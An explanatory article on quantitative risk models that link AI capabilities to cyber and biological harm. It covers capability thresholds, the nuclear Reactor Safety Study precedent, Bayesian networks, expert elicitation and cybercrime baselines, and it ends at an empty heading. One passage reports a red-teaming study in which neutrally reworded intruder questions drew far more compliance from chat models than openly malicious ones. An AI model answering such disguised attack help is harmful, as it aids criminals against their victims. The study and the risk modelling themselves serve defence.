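# Quantitative causal risk models linking AI capabilities to real-world harm

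## Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

A quantitative causal risk model of AI describes, step by step, how an AI system could contribute to damage in the world, and gives a number for each step. The steps run from what the system can do, through who might use it and what obstacles they would face, to the resulting damage in dollars or deaths. Researchers have built several such models since 2024, mostly for deliberate misuse in cyber attacks and biology. The researchers want to answer questions such as how much more damage from cyber attacks to expect next year if an AI system passes a difficult hacking test that earlier systems failed.

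Risk depends on the skill a test measures, but also on how many criminals would use the system, whether a lack of that skill had been holding them back, how well their targets defend themselves, and how much a successful attack harms the victim.

### Basic terms

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, defines risk as uncertainty about whether undesirable events will occur and about their consequences. A risk estimate therefore needs both a likelihood and a size of loss. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI system's ability to find flaws in software. Harm is the damage that occurs, measured in money, deaths or another stated unit. A scenario is one defined route from hazard to harm, with a stated actor, target and method, such as a criminal gang that locks the files of small firms and demands a ransom. The risk model assigns a number to each factor in the scenario,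 such as how many gangs are active or how often a break-in succeeds.

Baseline risk is the estimated harm if attackers had no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change that access to AI causes, usually expressed as a ratio to the baseline, and marginal risk is the harm that AI adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that ransom gangs would cost small firms $100 million a year without AI and $130 million with it. The baseline risk is $100 million, the uplift is a factor of 1.3 and the marginal risk is $30 million. The ratio alone can mislead, because even a tenfold uplift adds very little harm when the baseline is close to zero.

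These dollar figures are expected annual harm, which is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. Paté-Cornell calls that average insufficient for a decision maker who cares more about the extremes. Few governments would treat a loss of $30 million every year the same as a loss of $3 billion once a century, though both average $30 million a year.

### Capability thresholds and the complaints against them

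The large AI developers mostly manage dangerous abilities without estimates of this kind. Their published safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safety measures. A developer names an ability it considers dangerous, decides which safeguards each level requires, and tests new models to see which level they have reached. The safeguards may be refusals, monitoring, restricted access or tighter security around the model itself. OpenAI, for example, has defined one threshold as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model before release, whereas harm shows up only afterwards.

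In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that frameworks based on capability thresholds measure only the source of risk, not the harm. They leave out who the attackers are, whom they target and how the damage comes about. Capability tests are also indirect. A single benchmark score may reflect several abilities, and an ability that is harmless alone may become dangerous in combination with another. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" point to the right worry but are too loose to enforce consistently. US aviation, by contrast, has a risk threshold, which limits harmful outcomes themselves. Murray and colleagues cite the regulator's rule that failures which would prevent continued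 safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

The other complaint is that capability scores don't reflect the effect of safeguards. In the example of the invented gangs, if the developer starts monitoring its users and the yearly loss falls from $130 million to $110 million, the monitoring has removed two thirds of the marginal risk. But the model's underlying ability and its score on the hacking test stay the same. The developer had to install a safeguard because of the threshold, but can't use the threshold to measure how much the safeguard helped. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that capability tests cannot show whether proposed mitigations are commensurate with the threat. A developer can test the safeguard itself by counting how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but someone still has to work out what that refusal rate means for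 the number of successful attacks.

These criticisms come from people who offer an alternative. Murray co-wrote both papers, and SaferAI builds risk models. The critics seem right about what capability thresholds leave out, but that doesn't show that a risk model can estimate the missing factors reliably.

### What cyber evaluations leave out

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument for one field, cybersecurity. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, then at Cisco, start from the usual three parts of a risk assessment: identifying the hazard, analysing how often it will lead to an event, and analysing the consequences. Researchers identify a hazard when they choose a hacking skill to test. When they measure how well a language model performs, they do some of the frequency analysis, because attackers are more likely to use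 a tool that works, but they do not analyse the consequences.

The frequency analysis still has to account for adoption. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, needs little expertise, or helps them evade defences. To assess the consequences, they consider who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

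Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent emails at almost no cost, and several studies have found these emails effective. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing emails was probably never what limited them. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an AI-written email looks may measure the wrong skill.

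The evidence is suggestive at best. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may just be slow to adopt the tools, and a count of attacks does not measure whether each attack now fools more people or takes more money. Their own checklist would also have suggested rapid uptake, since by their account AI-written phishing cuts costs, scales well, needs little skill and may evade filters. Because the checklist gives its factors no weights, it can be used to explain the low uptake afterwards but could hardly have predicted it, which is a reason to quantify the steps between capability and harm.

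In a second example, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 neutrally worded questions of the kind an intruder might ask a chat assistant during an attack, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three models complied with 90 to 99 percent of the questions and answered 33 to 55 percent correctly. On an older set of openly malicious requests, the same models had complied only 8 to 34 percent of the time. Despite these results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because such an assistant speeds up known techniques only a little, does not multiply the number of victims, and does not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack from start to finish.

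"Moderate" is a qualitative rating, and it rests on two authors' judgement about models from 2024. They listed developments that would change their minds, including a freely downloadable model without safety training that scored much higher, and tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack. Their example shows that the same test result is compatible with very different levels of harm, but it doesn't establish the actual level.

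Lukošiūtė and Swanda also address the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so laboratories should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They agree that risk assessments, including their own, miss important considerations, but reply that researchers with limited time must set priorities somehow. The two positions are closer than they look, because a laboratory that tests widely still needs an estimate of harm before it decides how much protection a worrying result calls for.

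### The nuclear precedent

Advocates of risk models for AI often point to nuclear power, where regulators once knew roughly how bad an accident could be but not how likely it was. Wellock (2021), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this period in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Attempts in the 1960s to estimate the probability produced figures that the regulator's staff judged useless. One estimate, based on limited operating data, was that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. Another put the chance between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion per year.

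In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to try again. Before the study began, Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and mistakes that could cause it. They also used event trees, which work forwards from a first mishap to its possible outcomes. They gave each branch a probability and combined the probabilities. The work took nearly 60 experts and several million dollars. The final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* or WASH-1400, came out in October 1975.

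The Reactor Safety Study, WASH-1400, drew harsh criticism. Its executive summary set the risk of reactors beside those of air travel and other familiar dangers, as if analysts knew all of them equally well. After complaints from Congress, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel praised the method but criticised much of the execution. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), the commission's own short history, lists other faults the panel found, including optimistic assumptions about evacuation and poor treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error.

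The commission accepted the findings in January 1979. In its policy statement, it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. But it also supported wider use of the method in regulation and told staff to keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data behind them. Lewis (1979), a staff lawyer and not the panel's chairman, sent a copy of the statement to the parties in a licensing case.

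Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, coolant escaped, and the operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and faults that disable several systems at once, whereas regulators had traditionally worried most about the sudden rupture of a large pipe or vessel. Its 1974 draft had put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000, far above the one in a million that the industry tended to assume.

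It is less clear whether the accident bore out that probability. An online essay, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, compares the study's prediction of one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of plant operation with the 500 years or so that plants had accumulated by 1979. If the prediction was right, the chance of an accident that early was about 2.5 percent. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low, and one accident is not enough evidence to tell which. Four decades later, in a lecture that Bartel quotes, Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel, said the frequencies were "more or less right". The study's account of which accident sequences mattered has held up better than confidence in its estimate of the total accident frequency.

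Similarly, the hope for AI is that setting out a chain of explicit steps may expose a neglected weak point even when the final estimate is poor. Explicit numbers are also easier to correct. Murray and colleagues observe that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly records show no such rise, reviewers can look for the error, whereas a forecast of "significant" risk is much harder to prove wrong.

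It is unclear whether the comparison with reactors applies to AI. Reactor engineers could list the parts of a plant and look up how often valves fail. AI systems have general abilities and open-ended uses, and Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can specify their failures in advance to the same degree. AI harms can also involve attackers, who choose their methods. The online essay concludes more bluntly that the reactor study holds little lesson for AI, because it consisted of many small predictions in a narrow technical field. The executive summary is also a warning that a precise figure can be widely repeated without its margin of error.

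### Who builds the models

The first AI risk models dealt with the survival of humanity. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence in 2017, Joseph Carlsmith multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities in 2021, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project mapped the main disputes as a network of linked questions. Newer work covers narrower scenarios and measures harm in dollars or deaths, and the groups behind it differ mainly in where they get their numbers. Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm that can be traced to AI, so no group can rely on records alone.

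SaferAI has gone furthest with cyber attacks. Its researchers estimate the baseline without AI, then ask cybersecurity specialists how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Because specialists are scarce and slow to consult, SaferAI also prompts language models for the same estimates. John Halstead and Luca Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), rely more on past records and their own explicit estimates. They ask, for example, how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

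Krystal Jackson and others at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities. Analysts can revise the probabilities as test results and incident reports arrive, though they still need expert judgement where data are lacking. The Forecasting Research Institute directly asks specialists and people with strong forecasting records how likely a given harm would be if AI reached a given level of ability.

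## How a chain from capability to harm is calculated

The arithmetic of these models is mostly multiplication. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present SaferAI's models of nine kinds of cyber attack. For each scenario they estimate four factors and multiply them:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

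This example uses the ransom gangs again, with new invented figures. Without AI, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of harm a year. Suppose an AI system attracts 50 more gangs, lets each gang make 12 attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 3 percent, while the damage per success stays the same.

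| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.0 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $27 million | 2.7 |

No factor rises by more than half, but the total becomes 2.7 times as large because the ratios multiply. Murray and colleagues also report the product of the first two ratios as a "volume uplift" of 1.8, meaning 80 percent more attacks. They report the third ratio as an "efficacy uplift" of 1.5.

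Dividing the extra $17 million among the factors is harder. Changing only the number of gangs would add $5 million, changing only the success rate would add another $5 million, and changing only the number of attempts would add $2 million. These sum to $12 million, and the remaining $5 million arises only because the factors change together. Murray and colleagues divide the increase using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. They apply it to the logarithm of harm, which turns the multiplication into addition, so each factor's contribution depends only on the ratio of its new value to its old one. The number of gangs and the success rate each account for 41 percent of the uplift, and the number of attempts accounts for 18 percent.

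The ratio doesn't work for attacks that nobody attempts today, because the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. An analyst would have to estimate the number of such attackers directly.

### Splitting success into steps

An attack on a firm has several stages, and AI may help with some of them much more than with others. Analysts therefore split the probability of success using the chain rule:

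P(s) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

or, more compactly, P(s) = ∏ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁). Here s is the success of the whole attack, s₁ is success at the first step, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the gangs get into a firm's network in 10 percent of attempts, gain administrator control in 50 percent of the networks they have entered, and encrypt enough files to demand a ransom in 40 percent of the networks they control. Multiplying 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 gives the 2 percent of the baseline.

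Each step's probability has to refer only to attacks that succeeded at every earlier step. Firms that are easy to enter tend to have weak security in general, so an intruder is more likely to gain control there than in an average firm. An expert who estimated the probability of gaining control for an average firm would make the product of the probabilities too low.

The steps also show where AI increases the risk. If AI raises the chance of entry from 10 to 15 percent and changes nothing else, the success rate becomes 3 percent. The rate is also 3 percent if AI raises the chance of entry to 12 percent and the chance of encryption to 50 percent. Expected harm is the same in both cases, but a firm would do best to focus on preventing entry in the first case and should also strengthen its backups in the second.

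Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 objectives, such as initial access or stealing data. They include an objective only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They often set the probability of success for preparation, such as choosing targets, to 100 percent, because attackers who don't finish preparing never make an attempt. Any improvement in the quality of preparation must then be reflected in the later steps.

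Murray and colleagues also simplify the chain rule by asking experts to condition each step only on the one before it. This is exact if completing one step implies that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. It is less clearly valid when the steps have no fixed order or when an attacker repeats them, as often happens when an intruder moves from machine to machine. For repeated steps, the expert gives one overall probability for all the repetitions, which they admit is hard to estimate.

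Each step either succeeds or fails, so an intruder who gets in unnoticed counts the same as one who leaves traces, although the second is more likely to be caught later. Finer steps would capture more of these differences and are easier to match to particular AI tests. But in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that a detailed path inevitably omits routes that an expert would have considered when judging the broader step. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same small step, in which case their combined estimate may not describe any coherent attack.

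### Steps with more than one route

Some steps have parts, and the way to combine their probabilities depends on how the parts relate. SaferAI's models use three rules.

An AND rule applies when every part must succeed, and the probabilities multiply as in the chain above.

An OR rule applies when any part is enough and the attacker can try them all. For two independent routes A and B, the formula is

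P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose the gangs can enter a network through a deceptive email, which works 4 percent of the time, or through a flaw in the firm's website, which works 6.25 percent of the time. These add up to 10.25 percent, but that total counts twice the 0.25 percent of cases in which both would have worked. Subtracting 0.25 percent gives the 10 percent used above. With more routes, it is easier to multiply together each route's chance of failure and subtract the product from one.

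A CHOICE rule applies when any one part is enough but the attacker can try only one. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who can smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, and who cannot switch afterwards because that would risk exposure. The calculation also needs the probability that the attacker picks each route. If the gangs could try only one way in and always picked the website, their chance of entry would be 6.25 percent. The success rate of the whole attack would fall to 1.25 percent, and the baseline harm would fall from $10 million to $6.25 million. If they picked at random, the chance of entry would be about 5.1 percent. An AI system could therefore increase harm just by giving good advice on which route to take.

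The OR formula can overstate the chance of success when routes share a step. For example, two routes might both start with the same stolen password, which the gang obtains 10 percent of the time, and each then work half the time. Treating them as separate routes with a 5 percent chance each gives a combined chance of 9.75 percent. But both routes fail without the password, and with it at least one works 75 percent of the time, so the correct chance is 10 percent × 75 percent, or 7.5 percent. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps only once.

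They also leave out the "leak" term that Bayesian networks often include for unlisted routes. They say they do this for simplicity and do not claim to have found every route. Omitting the term gives unlisted routes a probability of zero, which lowers the estimated success rate.

### The Bayesian network

A Bayesian network combines these pieces in one diagram, with each variable as a node. A root node has no arrows coming in, so it needs only a starting probability. In SaferAI's models, the root node is the indicator, a benchmark score that represents the hardest task an AI system can complete. Arrows run from it to the number of actors, the attempts, the steps of the attack and the harm. Murray and colleagues tie each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes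 that pay people to report them.

In the running example, the root could have two values: "fails the test", which leads to the baseline column of the table, and "passes the test", which leads to the column with AI. If an analyst is only 60 percent sure that the system can pass, expected harm is 0.6 × $27 million + 0.4 × $10 million, or $20.2 million. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying the averages would give $18.9 million, which is too low because it ignores that the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the success rate all rise together when the system is more capable. Making all three depend on the same root accounts for this.

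Investigators can also use a network to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. Suppose gangs use the AI system in half of all attempts, and that attempts succeed 3 percent of the time with it and 2 percent without. An investigator who learns that one attempt succeeded should raise the probability that AI was involved from 50 to 60 percent, since 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.6. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes entering an observed outcome to see which conditions most probably led to it, and varying the root nodes to find out which ones matter most.

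SaferAI's simplified network cannot be used to answer all such questions. It gives the overall probability of success, which requires only the probability of each step given the one before. Murray and colleagues say it cannot, in general, give the probability of success at one step given success at another. For example, if investigators learned that attackers had stolen a firm's passwords, they could not use the network to calculate how likely the same attackers were to have moved on to other machines, unless the experts had estimated that particular pair of steps.

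Murray and colleagues also do not link the number of actors to the probability of success, though one would expect more gangs to take up a crime that succeeds more often. This omission directly affects the total. Suppose that in the example better defences push the success rate back from 3 to 2 percent after the AI system arrives. The number of gangs in the model stays at 150, so estimated harm is $18 million a year. If the 50 new gangs had taken up the crime only because of the higher success rate, they would leave, and harm would fall to $12 million. The model would therefore understate the value of the defences by $6 million a year.

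### When an arrow stands for a cause

An arrow from one variable to another in a Bayesian network may mean that the first causes the second, or only that knowing the first helps to predict the second. Reversing an arrow and adjusting the probabilities often gives a network that describes the same data equally well. Jackson and colleagues use the word "probabilistic" when they introduce the arrows, but later say that the diagram encodes causal relationships, such as the influence of an AI model's autonomy on how far an attack can scale. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that the causal structure of a network is a strong assumption and can be difficult to validate fully.

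The distinction between observing a high score and making a system more capable matters when someone wants to act on the result. An insurer predicting next year's losses needs the probability of harm given an observed high score, P(harm | high score). A developer deciding whether to build a more capable system needs to know what harm the added capability would cause. These two quantities can differ for several reasons.

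One reason is that a benchmark score is only a sign of ability. A developer could train a system on the answers to the test, which would raise the score without helping the gangs. The network's $27 million figure would then be wrong. In a full causal diagram, the underlying ability would be a separate node with arrows to both the score and the attack factors. Drawing the arrow straight from the score to the factors works as long as score and ability move together, but it gives the wrong answer when someone changes one without the other.

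Another reason is that other things change with time. Suppose harm was $10 million in a year when AI systems failed the test and $27 million in a later year when they passed. Suppose also that harm would have reached $14 million by then even if AI systems had still failed, because more firms had moved online. The observed ratio is 2.7, while the uplift caused by AI is 27 ÷ 14, or about 1.9. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to test their models on attack statistics, since AI capabilities and attack trends are both changing quickly.

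SaferAI avoids part of the problem by asking experts to judge how well attackers would do if they had full access to a system of a given ability, rather than to extrapolate from a past correlation between scores and losses. The experts' answers are causal estimates, but they are only as good as the experts' understanding of attacks because, as Murray and colleagues concede, no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in a factor.

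The claim that the new capability would add $17 million a year therefore holds only if the system has the wider skills that experts associate with the score, the gangs can use those skills without restriction (as SaferAI assumes), and nothing else that affects the baseline changes. Even then, a developer that withholds its system prevents little or none of the $17 million if the gangs can already download an equally capable one for free. To estimate the effect of a single release, an analyst would have to compare the best AI available to attackers with and without that release.

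### From a best guess to a distribution

SaferAI's researchers work with ranges because nobody knows exactly how often ransom gangs succeed. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between them. The researchers then fit a probability distribution to these answers. For example, in a baseline estimate for ransomware attacks on small firms, Murray and colleagues put the chance that attackers run malicious code on the victim's machines at 50 percent, with a range from 20 to 90 percent.

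They use the beta distribution for probabilities because it cannot go below 0 or above 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Its peak, or mode, is at (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2) when both are greater than one, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). Suppose an expert's best guess for the gangs' success rate is 2 percent, with 90 percent confidence that it lies between 0.8 and 6.1 percent. A beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 99 fits these answers. It peaks at 2 percent, but its mean is 2.9 percent because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

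Expected harm depends on the mean. With 100 gangs, 10 attempts each and $500,000 per success, the calculation now gives $14.7 million, although the best guess for every factor is unchanged. Murray and colleagues therefore do not just multiply best guesses. They cite research finding that experts asked for a central value tend to give the most likely value, so they treat the best guess as the mode and take the mean from the fitted curve.

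Numbers of gangs and dollar losses have no natural upper limit. For these SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a version of the beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. With the best guess m as its peak, its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

The expert's best guess is m, and a computer searches for the values of a and b that best fit the expert's stated range. If the best guess is 100 gangs and the fitted limits are 40 and 280, the mean is 120. Combined with the mean success rate of 2.9 percent, this raises expected harm to $17.6 million. The curve assigns zero probability to anything above b, which is a weakness when losses have heavy tails, because a few disasters can then account for most of the average loss.

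The difference between the best guess and the mean can also distort uplift, which SaferAI calculates as mean harm with AI divided by mean baseline harm. Suppose AI raises the best guess for the success rate from 2 to 2.1 percent, but the expert now gives a narrow, symmetrical range. The mean falls from 2.9 to 2.1 percent, so AI seems to have made the gangs less successful. Expected harm also fell in two of SaferAI's nine models, those for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. Murray and colleagues explain that the language models standing in for experts argued that current AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers, and that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

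### Combining the factors by simulation

Multiplying the means gives only a single figure and works only if the factors are independent. Monte Carlo simulation avoids both limits. In each round, the computer fixes the benchmark score, picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the annual harm. After thousands of rounds, the results form a distribution, and analysts can read the mean and any percentile from it. More rounds do not improve the inputs, and Touzet and colleagues describe simulations with poor input distributions as "garbage in, garbage out".

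The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages and leaves out chance variation from year to year. Even if everyone knew that exactly 2 percent of attempts succeed in the long run, the number of successes in a year with 1,000 attempts would typically differ from 20 by four or five. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would include this variation, but they use a single level to keep the model simple. Their results can therefore support the statement "we are 90 percent confident that expected annual harm exceeds $10 million", but not the statement that next year's harm has a 90 percent chance of exceeding $10 million.

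SaferAI draws all the factors in a round from the same expert because an expert's estimates depend on each other. Suppose two experts agree on 10 attempts per gang and a 2 percent success rate. One pictures 400 small gangs that cause $100,000 of damage per success, which comes to $8 million a year. The other pictures 25 professional gangs that cause $2 million per success, which comes to $10 million. If the computer drew the number of gangs from one expert and the damage from the other, it would sometimes combine 400 gangs with $2 million per success and get $160 million, which neither expert would accept. If every combination were equally likely, the average would be about $45 million, five times the experts' average of $9 million.

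Mixing experts' estimates can also hide disagreement. Suppose an optimist expects 100 gangs and a 2 percent success rate, while a pessimist expects 200 gangs and 4 percent. With 10 attempts per gang and $500,000 per success, their totals are $10 million and $40 million. A simulation that mixes their estimates would often combine one expert's number of gangs with the other's success rate and give $20 million, a moderate total that neither expert predicted.

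Because the computer picks each expert equally often, the final distribution is an equal mixture of the experts' views. This keeps minority opinions in the result, but it also lets one extreme opinion move the mean a long way. If eight experts put expected annual harm at $27 million and a ninth puts it at $500 million, the mean is about $80 million, while the median stays at $27 million. SaferAI's results for ransomware against small firms were similarly skewed. When Murray and colleagues combined human experts' estimates, the mean harm with AI exceeded at least three quarters of the simulated values.

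## Models filled from past records and the authors' own estimates

Past records should help most with the baseline, because cybercrime has a long history without AI. Yet published estimates of its worldwide cost run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, partly because security vendors gain publicity from alarming figures and partly because estimators count different things. For example, the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures included halted operations and lost investor confidence in its projection of $10.5 trillion for 2025.

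### The global cybercrime baseline

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, reviews 27 estimates of cybercrime damages and then builds its own. It counts the money criminals take, the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and spending on prevention. It leaves out lost business, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, because estimates of those depend more on judgement. It includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use data stolen by hacking to defraud the people it describes.

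| Cost | Source | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | US academic survey, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Direct losses and response costs of businesses | UK government survey, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Additional defence spending | Global spending on cybersecurity | $100 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion |

Their 90 percent interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although their outline of the same report gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion. Surveys of victims include losses that nobody reported to the police, but a few large losses can dominate the results. If one person in a sample of 5,000 has lost $500,000, that answer alone adds $100 to the average loss per person, or $25 billion across a population of 250 million. Scaling up from Britain and the United States also assumes that losses in other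 countries follow the size of their economies.

The total is needed to convert a percentage increase into dollars. If the baseline is $500 billion, a 20 percent increase adds $100 billion a year, an amount that some AI developers treat as a reason for extra safeguards. A 2 percent increase adds $10 billion, as much as high-end estimates of the damage from the WannaCry computer worm. Lukošiūtė and colleagues point out that AI could cause increases of this size just by making existing crimes more efficient. The increase needed to add $100 billion is 10 percent if the baseline is at the top of the range and 100 percent if it is at the bottom.

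If defence spending counts as damage, measured harm rises when firms buy more protection because they fear AI, even if criminals steal no more than before. An analyst who wants to know how much AI helps attackers would have to subtract that spending.

### What the records leave out

Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, in 859,532 complaints. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats this total as a lower bound. The FBI total is about a thirtieth of the GovAI estimate. Under-reporting explains only part of the gap, because the FBI mainly counts money that went from victims to criminals, while the GovAI figure covers the whole world and includes repairs and prevention.

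Under-reporting can make a risk model underestimate the harm AI adds. In the earlier example, ransom gangs caused $10 million of harm a year without AI, through 20 successes in 1,000 attempts. If only five of the 20 victims report the crime, the recorded harm is $2.5 million. An analyst who multiplies that baseline by the correct uplift of 2.7 gets $6.75 million, and so estimates AI's marginal risk at $4.25 million a year when it is really $17 million.

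Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 percent in 2025, to $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The number of complaints rose by at least 16 percent, to more than one million. There may have been more victims, or more of them may have come forward, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the totals alone.

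Failed attacks cause a different problem, because most of them lead to no complaint. Suppose an analyst knows about the gangs' 20 successes but has found only 200 of their 1,000 attempts. The success rate looks like 10 percent when it is really 2 percent. The baseline harm still comes out at $10 million, because the undercounted attempts and the inflated success rate cancel out. The errors no longer cancel when the analyst estimates the effect of AI. If an expert judges that gangs with AI would succeed 12 percent of the time, the analyst calculates an efficacy uplift of 1.2 when the true figure is 6.

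Recent records also include some AI-assisted crime, so they no longer cleanly measure baseline risk, which excludes help from AI. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count complaints about AI-related scams. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of all losses reported that year, though victims can mention AI only if they noticed or suspected it. If AI had already raised the gangs' recorded harm from $10 million to $13 million, an analyst who used $13 million as the baseline would calculate an uplift of 2.1 instead of 2.7.

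Analysts could estimate harm without AI from records made before 2023, but those records would also leave out every other change since, such as growth in online business. Lukošiūtė and colleagues' $500 billion is an estimate of what cybercrime costs today, so it is not strictly a figure for a world without AI, although Anterola and colleagues use it as one. For now, the correction is probably small compared with the interval, which runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

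Because that interval is so wide, Lukošiūtė and colleagues conclude that nobody could see a gradual AI-driven increase directly in the damage totals. They suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire.

### Finding the expensive steps of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar approach. They used more than 12,000 recorded instances of attempted AI use in cyber attacks to choose representative types of attack. They then divided each attack into stages using the Cyber Kill Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that follows an intrusion from early scouting to the attacker's final goal.

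In Murray and colleagues' summary of the method, experts next estimate the resources an attacker needs for each step. A step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of the resources for the whole attack. The researchers then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for the bottlenecks.

Suppose a ransom attack costs a gang $10,000, including $500 for writing emails and $5,000 for moving through the victim's network. Of these two steps, only moving through the network is a bottleneck. If AI halved the cost of writing the emails, the gang would save $250, or 2.5 percent of the total, compared with $2,500, or 25 percent, if it halved the cost of moving through the network. The small saving on emails would help explain why fluent AI-written emails had so little visible effect on phishing in 2023.

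The method is useful for choosing what to test. A laboratory with time for only a few evaluations learns more from a test of network intrusion than from another test of email writing. But the choice depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If the analyst splits a step that takes 15 percent of the resources into two steps of 7.5 percent each, the same work no longer qualifies as a bottleneck.

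To estimate harm from a saving, an analyst would also need to know whether a gang that saves $2,500 launches more attacks, chooses better-defended victims or keeps the money. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that each step succeeds, which they think would apply to more kinds of risk than cost does. The two measures can give different results, because a skilled gang may spend little on a step and still fail at it often. AI that doubled its success rate there would hardly show up in a comparison of costs.

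The 12,000 instances are good evidence of where attackers want AI's help, but any given attempt may have achieved nothing. They also exclude attempts that nobody detected, which may include the most skilful ones.

### The Berkeley phishing network

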